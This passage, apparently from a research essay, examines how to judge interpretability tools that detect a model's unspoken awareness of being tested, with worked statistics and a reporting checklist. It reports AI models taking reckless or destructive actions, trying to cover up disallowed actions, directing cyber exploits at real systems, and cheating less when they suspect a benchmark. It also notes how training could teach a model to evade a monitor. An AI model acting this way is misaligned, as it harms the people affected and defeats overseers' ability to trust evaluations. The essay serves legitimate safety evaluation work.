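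Koukounari and colleagues also found that having some known answers helped a lot, and much more than choosing the right model, though it did not remove all the bias. With known answers for 20% of their 250 simulated people, the remaining bias in sensitivity was at most about 10 percentage points. With known answers for 50%, there was little bias in specificity, whichever model they fitted.

Which transcripts an evaluator checks also matters. Shared false alarms are among the transcripts that both tools flag. If the evaluator could learn the truth about ten of the 121 such transcripts in population 2, the independence model predicts that about nine would be aware, and the model with *c*₀ = 0.041 predicts that none would. Shared misses are among the transcripts that neither tool flags. In population 1, 4.5% of these are aware if errors are independent and 35% are if *c*₁ is 0.10, so checking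 50 of them would yield about two aware transcripts or about 18. An evaluator who checks only flagged transcripts would miss this difference. The evaluator should choose transcripts at random within each combination of results and record how many transcripts each combination contains, so that the model can weight them correctly.

For unspoken test awareness, any known answers are hard to get. Natural transcripts in which the model eventually says that it suspects a test are a partial source. The evaluator can run the tools only on tokens before that statement, so that they can't simply detect the words. But the model may not yet have been suspicious at those tokens, and suspicion it later states may be stronger than suspicion it never mentions.

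Planted cases are the other source of known answers, but they help only if the tools make the same errors on them as on natural cases. Suppose two tools both detect 85% of planted suspicion but only 50% of natural suspicion, and miss the same natural cases. If the evaluator enters the planted cases as known answers, they will pull the estimated sensitivity towards 85% and hide the shared misses they were supposed to reveal. The evaluator could instead let sensitivity differ between planted and natural cases, but then the planted cases would provide no information about sensitivity on natural ones.

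## From test results to a safety claim

Anthropic already uses interpretability tools in the safety assessments it publishes with new Claude models. Some conclusions in these assessments are about things the tools found, and others rest partly on the tools finding nothing. The first kind depends on the tools' false positive rate, and the second on their false negative rate.

### How Anthropic uses model internals

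A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes white-box analyses, which examine the model's activations as well as its output. They cover aggressive actions, attempts to cover up wrongdoing, and unspoken awareness of being tested. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card, reports that when the model misbehaved, the tools regularly showed representations of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. The assessment found no coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. Anthropic considered the model its best aligned so far, but warned that its current methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems.

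Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for the pair reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. The card also reported that grader awareness, a model's recognition that something will score its work, increased during training and was lower in real use. Steering against grader awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks, which is some evidence that it affects behaviour.

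Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings connected the awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from the new system card, which cheema quotes and criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

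Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks compute. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two priorities are monitoring for misaligned behaviour that the model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The second has become more pressing because Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

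It is hard to tell how much the white-box results contribute to the final judgement. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low, because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. People could observe that behaviour without reading activations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from the 5.2 models is still low, but *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes Anthropic's incremental risk assessments as "a function of vibes", since people gather a lot of data and then make an overall judgement.

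Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out its reasoning more formally. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and still unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. Four arguments support this claim:

| Argument | Anthropic's wording for the misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed adversarially | Somewhat unlikely |
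| The training processes it actually used | Somewhat unlikely |
| Its alignment assessment of the models | Unlikely |

None of the four arguments alone shows that misalignment is "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. If each argument cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of 3, for example, four independent arguments would cut them by a factor of 81, but four that all fail in the same circumstances would cut them only by a factor of 3. The first and last arguments could well fail together. If an assessment can't detect some kind of misalignment in a new model, a similar assessment would probably have missed it in the earlier models too, so experience with those models would look reassuring even if they were misaligned.

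### Finding something and finding nothing

The claim that the tool found suspicion in a transcript needs different evidence from the claim that it found none. A positive finding gives people something to investigate. When descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned Russian before the model switched languages, researchers searched the training data for a cause and found one. A negative finding gives them no such lead, so its value depends almost entirely on how often the tool would have flagged the transcript if the model had been suspicious.

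Take 1,000 transcripts like the blackmail one, and suppose that the model suspected a test in 10% of them. (All the numbers in this illustration are invented.) The tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 80 of the 100 aware transcripts and 90 of the 900 unaware ones, so a flagged transcript has a 47% chance of being aware. It leaves 20 aware and 810 unaware transcripts unflagged. A clear result therefore lowers the probability from 10% to 20/830, or 2.4%. In general,

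odds after a clear result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

Now suppose the 80% sensitivity was measured on planted cases, and the tool's sensitivity to natural suspicion is only 40%. The tool then misses 60 aware transcripts instead of 20, and a clear result lowers the probability only to 60/870, or 6.9%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities, with specificity still at 90%.

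| Probability before | After a flag, 80% sensitivity | After a flag, 40% sensitivity | After a clear result, 80% sensitivity | After a clear result, 40% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 47% | 31% | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 89% | 80% | 18% | 40% |

Specificity affects clear results much less than flags. If it were 80% instead of 90%, with sensitivity back at 80%, a clear result would lower the probability from 10% to 2.7% instead of 2.4%, while a flag would raise it to only 31%. This is a problem for safety claims, because negative controls can measure specificity, but clear results depend more on sensitivity to natural cases, for which evaluators usually have only a range. With the sensitivities of 15% to 85% in the earlier illustration of five planting methods, a clear result would leave a probability between 1.8% and 9.5%, and the upper end is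 barely below the 10% the developer started with.

#### When two tools find nothing

A second tool with the same error rates could reduce the chance that a cleared transcript is an aware one. If the two tools' errors are independent, only 4 of the 100 aware transcripts and 729 of the 900 unaware ones pass both. A transcript that passes both then has a 4/733, or 0.5%, probability of being aware.

If the second tool misses the same 20 aware transcripts as the first, and only their false alarms are independent, both tools clear 20 aware transcripts and 729 unaware ones. The probability that a transcript cleared by both is aware is then 20/749, or 2.7%. This is slightly higher than after one clear result, because the second tool catches no more aware transcripts and wrongly flags 81 unaware ones that the first had cleared. An evaluator who assumed independence would report about a fifth of the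 correct probability.

More tools can't fix this if they share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 20% chance that natural suspicion takes a form that none of the available tools can detect. The 10% starting probability then includes 2% for suspicion that every tool will miss. Even if the tools detected all other suspicion and never raised a false alarm, there would still be a 2.2% chance (0.02/0.92) that the model was suspicious in a transcript that passed all of them. Such a blind spot is more likely when the tools share a layer, dictionary or grader. The developer can get below 2.2% only with evidence about the blind spot, such as natural cases whose status is known from some other source.

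#### Working back from the decision

It can help to start with the decision and calculate how good the tool would have to be. Suppose a developer will rely on a transcript only if the probability that the model suspected a test is below 5%. If that probability is 10% before the tool is used, and the tool's specificity is 90%, a clear result is enough when sensitivity is above about 57%. In the five-method illustration, sensitivity is high enough for documents (85%), example conversations (75%) and preference pairs (60%), but not for integrated preference pairs (30%) or distillation (15%). The decision then depends on which planted cases resemble natural suspicion. The developer should investigate that next, because a more precise estimate for any one method wouldn't help.

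### How little a perfect record proves

Suppose a tool finds every planted behaviour in a test. Its measured miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If it found all *n* of *n* independent behaviours, the upper limit for its miss rate at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This limit is the miss rate at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time. The last column of the table shows the probability that remains after a clear result, assuming a miss rate at this limit, a 10% prior probability, and 90% specificity.

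| Independent behaviours, all found | Upper limit for the miss rate | Probability after a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 3.7% |
| 14 | 19% | 2.3% |
| 56 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.1% |

(These are one-sided limits. The two-sided intervals used earlier for negative controls would give 23% for 14 behaviours.)

Treating AuditBench's 56 models as independent would give an upper limit of 5% on the miss rate, while counting only its 14 behaviours gives 19%. The right limit lies between these figures, because a tool can find a behaviour in one model and miss it in another. If the correlation between models with the same behaviour were 0.5, the formula for the effective number of cases would give about 22, and the limit would be about 13%. Leaving out the six behaviours that AuditBench's researchers used for development leaves eight, which raises the 19% limit to 31%.

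All these limits also assume that the tested behaviours are a random sample of those the tool will face. In practice, researchers choose behaviours they can think of and know how to plant. A tool could catch all 299 of them and still miss one nobody thought of, and the formula can't account for that.

### When the model often suspects a test

A developer could hardly claim that Mythos 5.2 rarely suspects a test, since the audit reported that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts. Estimating the true prevalence from that figure requires the error rates of the whole process, including the investigator and the judge. If sensitivity were 80%, the corrected prevalence would be 47% with a specificity of 90%, but 26% with a specificity of 70%. The increase from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2 is meaningful only if the error rates were about the same for both models.

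The safety claim then has to be that the model behaves much the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance, and objects that Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that awareness of being tested has on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

To see why the estimate is needed, suppose, with invented numbers, that the model misbehaves in 1% of audit transcripts and suspects it is being tested in 43%.

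| Effect of suspicion | Rate of misbehaviour without it |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| It prevents all misbehaviour, and is equally likely in every scenario | 1.75% |
| It prevents all misbehaviour, and occurs only in scenarios where the model would otherwise misbehave | 44% |
| It causes all the misbehaviour, because the model thinks nothing real is at stake | 0% |

The 44% is a worst case, but the assumption behind it isn't absurd, because scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave are often the most contrived and so may also be the ones it finds most suspicious. Even an accurate measurement of prevalence can't distinguish these rows by itself.

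Researchers can estimate the effect by changing what the model believes and measuring the difference in its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that added one line to a task designed to tempt models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

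The research, which its author describes as very tentative, used one task and a wording chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work. The model could also have taken the line as a hint to behave well, whatever it believed. But it may already have suspected a test in some runs without the line, so the full effect of suspicion could be larger than 27 points. Even so, a small experiment like this is better evidence of whether a clean test result would hold in real use than another measurement of how often the model is suspicious.

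Interpretability tools can help by changing a model's belief that it is being tested without changing the prompt. Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both include experiments that inhibit the internal representations of evaluation awareness. If the model misbehaves more under this intervention, but not under random changes of the same size, its good behaviour depended partly on suspecting a test. If its behaviour stays the same, the conclusion is weaker, because the intervention may have left much of that suspicion in place. Like other null results, this one needs a sensitivity check. For example, researchers could apply the same intervention to a model trained to behave well only when it recognises a test, and see whether the bad behaviour returns.

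### What each kind of evidence can support

The next table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence can carry for the blackmail example, and the assumption it relies on.

| Evidence | Strongest claim | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Negative controls | On transcripts like these, the tool's false-alarm rate is at most *x*% | Natural unaware transcripts differ from the controls, or some controls contain suspicion |
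| Planted cases | The tool detects suspicion planted in these ways at these rates | Someone applies the rates to natural suspicion, which leaves different traces |
| An imperfect reference | On natural transcripts, the tool's sensitivity and specificity are about *x* and *y*, given the reference's error rates | Those error rates are wrong for natural cases, or the tool and the reference make the same mistakes |
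| Agreement between tools | The result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one tool | The tools respond to the same misleading cue |
| Latent class estimates | Under the stated assumptions, the error rates and prevalence lie within this range | Errors are more dependent than assumed, error rates change between populations, or there are more than two kinds of case |

The claims further down the table are more informative about natural transcripts, but their assumptions are harder to check. An evaluator can read the controls to judge whether they resemble real transcripts, but cannot tell from a latent class model's output whether two tools share errors.

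Different kinds of evidence are most useful when one can be used to check an assumption behind another. Two tools may agree only because they respond to the same cue, which negative controls in exam format can reveal. If a latent class model estimates a sensitivity of 85% on natural transcripts, but the tool found only 30% of subtle planted cases, either the natural suspicion is obvious or errors shared between tools have inflated the estimate. The evaluator can then examine the natural cases more closely instead of averaging the two figures.

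None of the five claims is about how the model would treat a real engineer. To draw a conclusion about that, a developer also needs evidence about how suspicion affects the model's behavior and a reason to think the scenarios resemble the situations the model will face. Interpretability tools can help with the first but contribute little to the second.

### Should developers rely on model internals?

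Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability was unlikely to become a highly reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. Nanda had previously believed it was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. Nanda replied that people who argue this are holding interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests. Interpretability tools also make errors, models appear to represent many concepts with overlapping directions (superposition), and it is extremely hard to prove that an investigation missed nothing.

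By the calculations above, a tool with 90% specificity would need a sensitivity of about 99.2% for one negative result to lower a 10% probability to 0.1%. To establish that sensitivity at 95% confidence, the tool would have to detect about 370 independent behaviours without missing one, and those behaviours would have to be representative of natural ones. No existing collection of behaviours is close to meeting these requirements.

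One response is that developers don't need to prove that deception is absent, only to tell whether it is becoming more or less common from one model to the next. This goal is more realistic, but it requires error rates that stay fairly constant as the models change. Another response is that behavioural tests look good partly because researchers try them on planted models, which have had little training to appear trustworthy. Commercial models have had much more, so their answers may be less informative. That is plausible, though the same training could also change the internal signs that the tools rely on.

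Nanda didn't recommend abandoning interpretability. Developers can combine several imperfect safeguards, and even an unreliable tool can help if its errors differ from those of the other methods. Nanda was unsure about the forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find much better methods.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith, Nanda and six colleagues. The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and measures its progress with empirical feedback. This helps with evaluation because a tool can prove useful on a task with a known answer even if nobody can confirm its description of the model's mechanism. In one such test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately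 misaligned model, and agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed the baselines. Some succeeded even without access to the model's training data.

A tool's usefulness on real tasks is better evidence for trusting the problems it finds than for concluding that a model has none when it finds nothing. A tool that finds six out of ten problems is useful to an engineer, who can confirm and fix each one. Because the same tool misses the other four, a clear result gives a developer only weak evidence that a model has no problems. A tool can also succeed on real tasks by detecting a correlate of the problem, which works only until the correlation breaks.

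Lindsey argues that developers will need to examine models' internals more as their written reasoning becomes less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models leave more of their important reasoning unwritten, people who read only the text will miss more of it.

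This is a good reason to develop the tools, but it doesn't make them more accurate. It could increase their uplift. In the CHIVE experiments, tools that read activations added nothing to what an agent could work out from the transcript, and they would have more to add if transcripts contained less. But the same trend makes the tools harder to evaluate, because judges who read transcripts become worse references and the model eventually states its suspicion in fewer natural cases. Developers would rely on the tools more while having fewer ways to measure their errors, so it makes sense to collect natural cases with known answers now, while models still write down much of what they are thinking.

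Lindsey also notes that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A claim about this is usually a counterfactual claim about a single run, so investigators have a better chance of settling it when they can rerun the situation with the suspected cause removed.

### A reporting checklist

STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) is medicine's standard list of what a study of a diagnostic test should report. The 2015 version has 30 items. STARD-BLCM, published in 2017, adapts it for studies that use Bayesian latent class models. The lists let readers see where a study might be biased, but following them doesn't guarantee that the study is sound. The first table adapts STARD to interpretability tools.

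| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision that the result will inform, and what else will inform it |
| Claim | The target condition, the unit, and whether the claim is about presence, use or role |
| Cases | How the evaluator chose them, their formats and topics, and which ones helped to develop the tool |
| Tool | The version, layer, random seed, question wording, grader, and rule for combining results |
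| Threshold | Its value, the cases used to set it, and whether the evaluator set it before seeing the results |
| Reference standard | How the evaluator decided the true status of each group of cases, and the likely errors |
| Blinding | Whether investigators knew the possible behaviours, and whether those judging the reference saw the tool's output |
| Severity | How strong the condition was, how researchers planted it, and the results for each method |
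| Unusable results | How many outputs were too vague to score, and how the evaluator counted them |
| Counts | Flagged and unflagged cases with and without the condition, separately for each group |
| Precision | Confidence intervals based on the number of independent cases |
| Baseline | The result for the same investigator without the tool but with the same budget |
| Clear results | The probability before and after, for the whole plausible range of sensitivity |
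| Scope | The models and situations to which the results may not apply |
| Openness | The plan written in advance, the data and code, and who built and paid for the tool |

A study that uses a latent class model should add the following items, based on the concerns of STARD-BLCM.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Hidden condition | What the model treats as the truth, and why all the tools should detect that same condition |
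| Unknowns | The number of unknowns and independent frequencies, and what rules out the mirror solution |
| Dependence | Which tools may share errors, why, and how the model allows for it |
| Populations | Why error rates should be the same in each, or how the model lets them vary |
| Priors | Each prior, its source, and how much the estimates change with other reasonable priors |
| Fitting | The software, the starting values, and evidence that the estimates had settled |
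| Fit | The checks used, and whether they could have detected a serious violation |
| Range | The estimates under every plausible assumption about shared errors |

Evaluators of AI models need three more items that have no close equivalent in medicine:

- **Training against the tool.** State whether the developer used the tool's results, or those of a similar tool, to train or select the model. Training can teach a model to avoid the signs that a tool detects without removing the condition.
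- **Exposure.** State whether the training data could have included the test scenarios, the list of planted behaviours, or descriptions of the tool.
- **Expiry.** Name the model version tested, and the changes after which someone should repeat the evaluation, such as further training or a new model generation.
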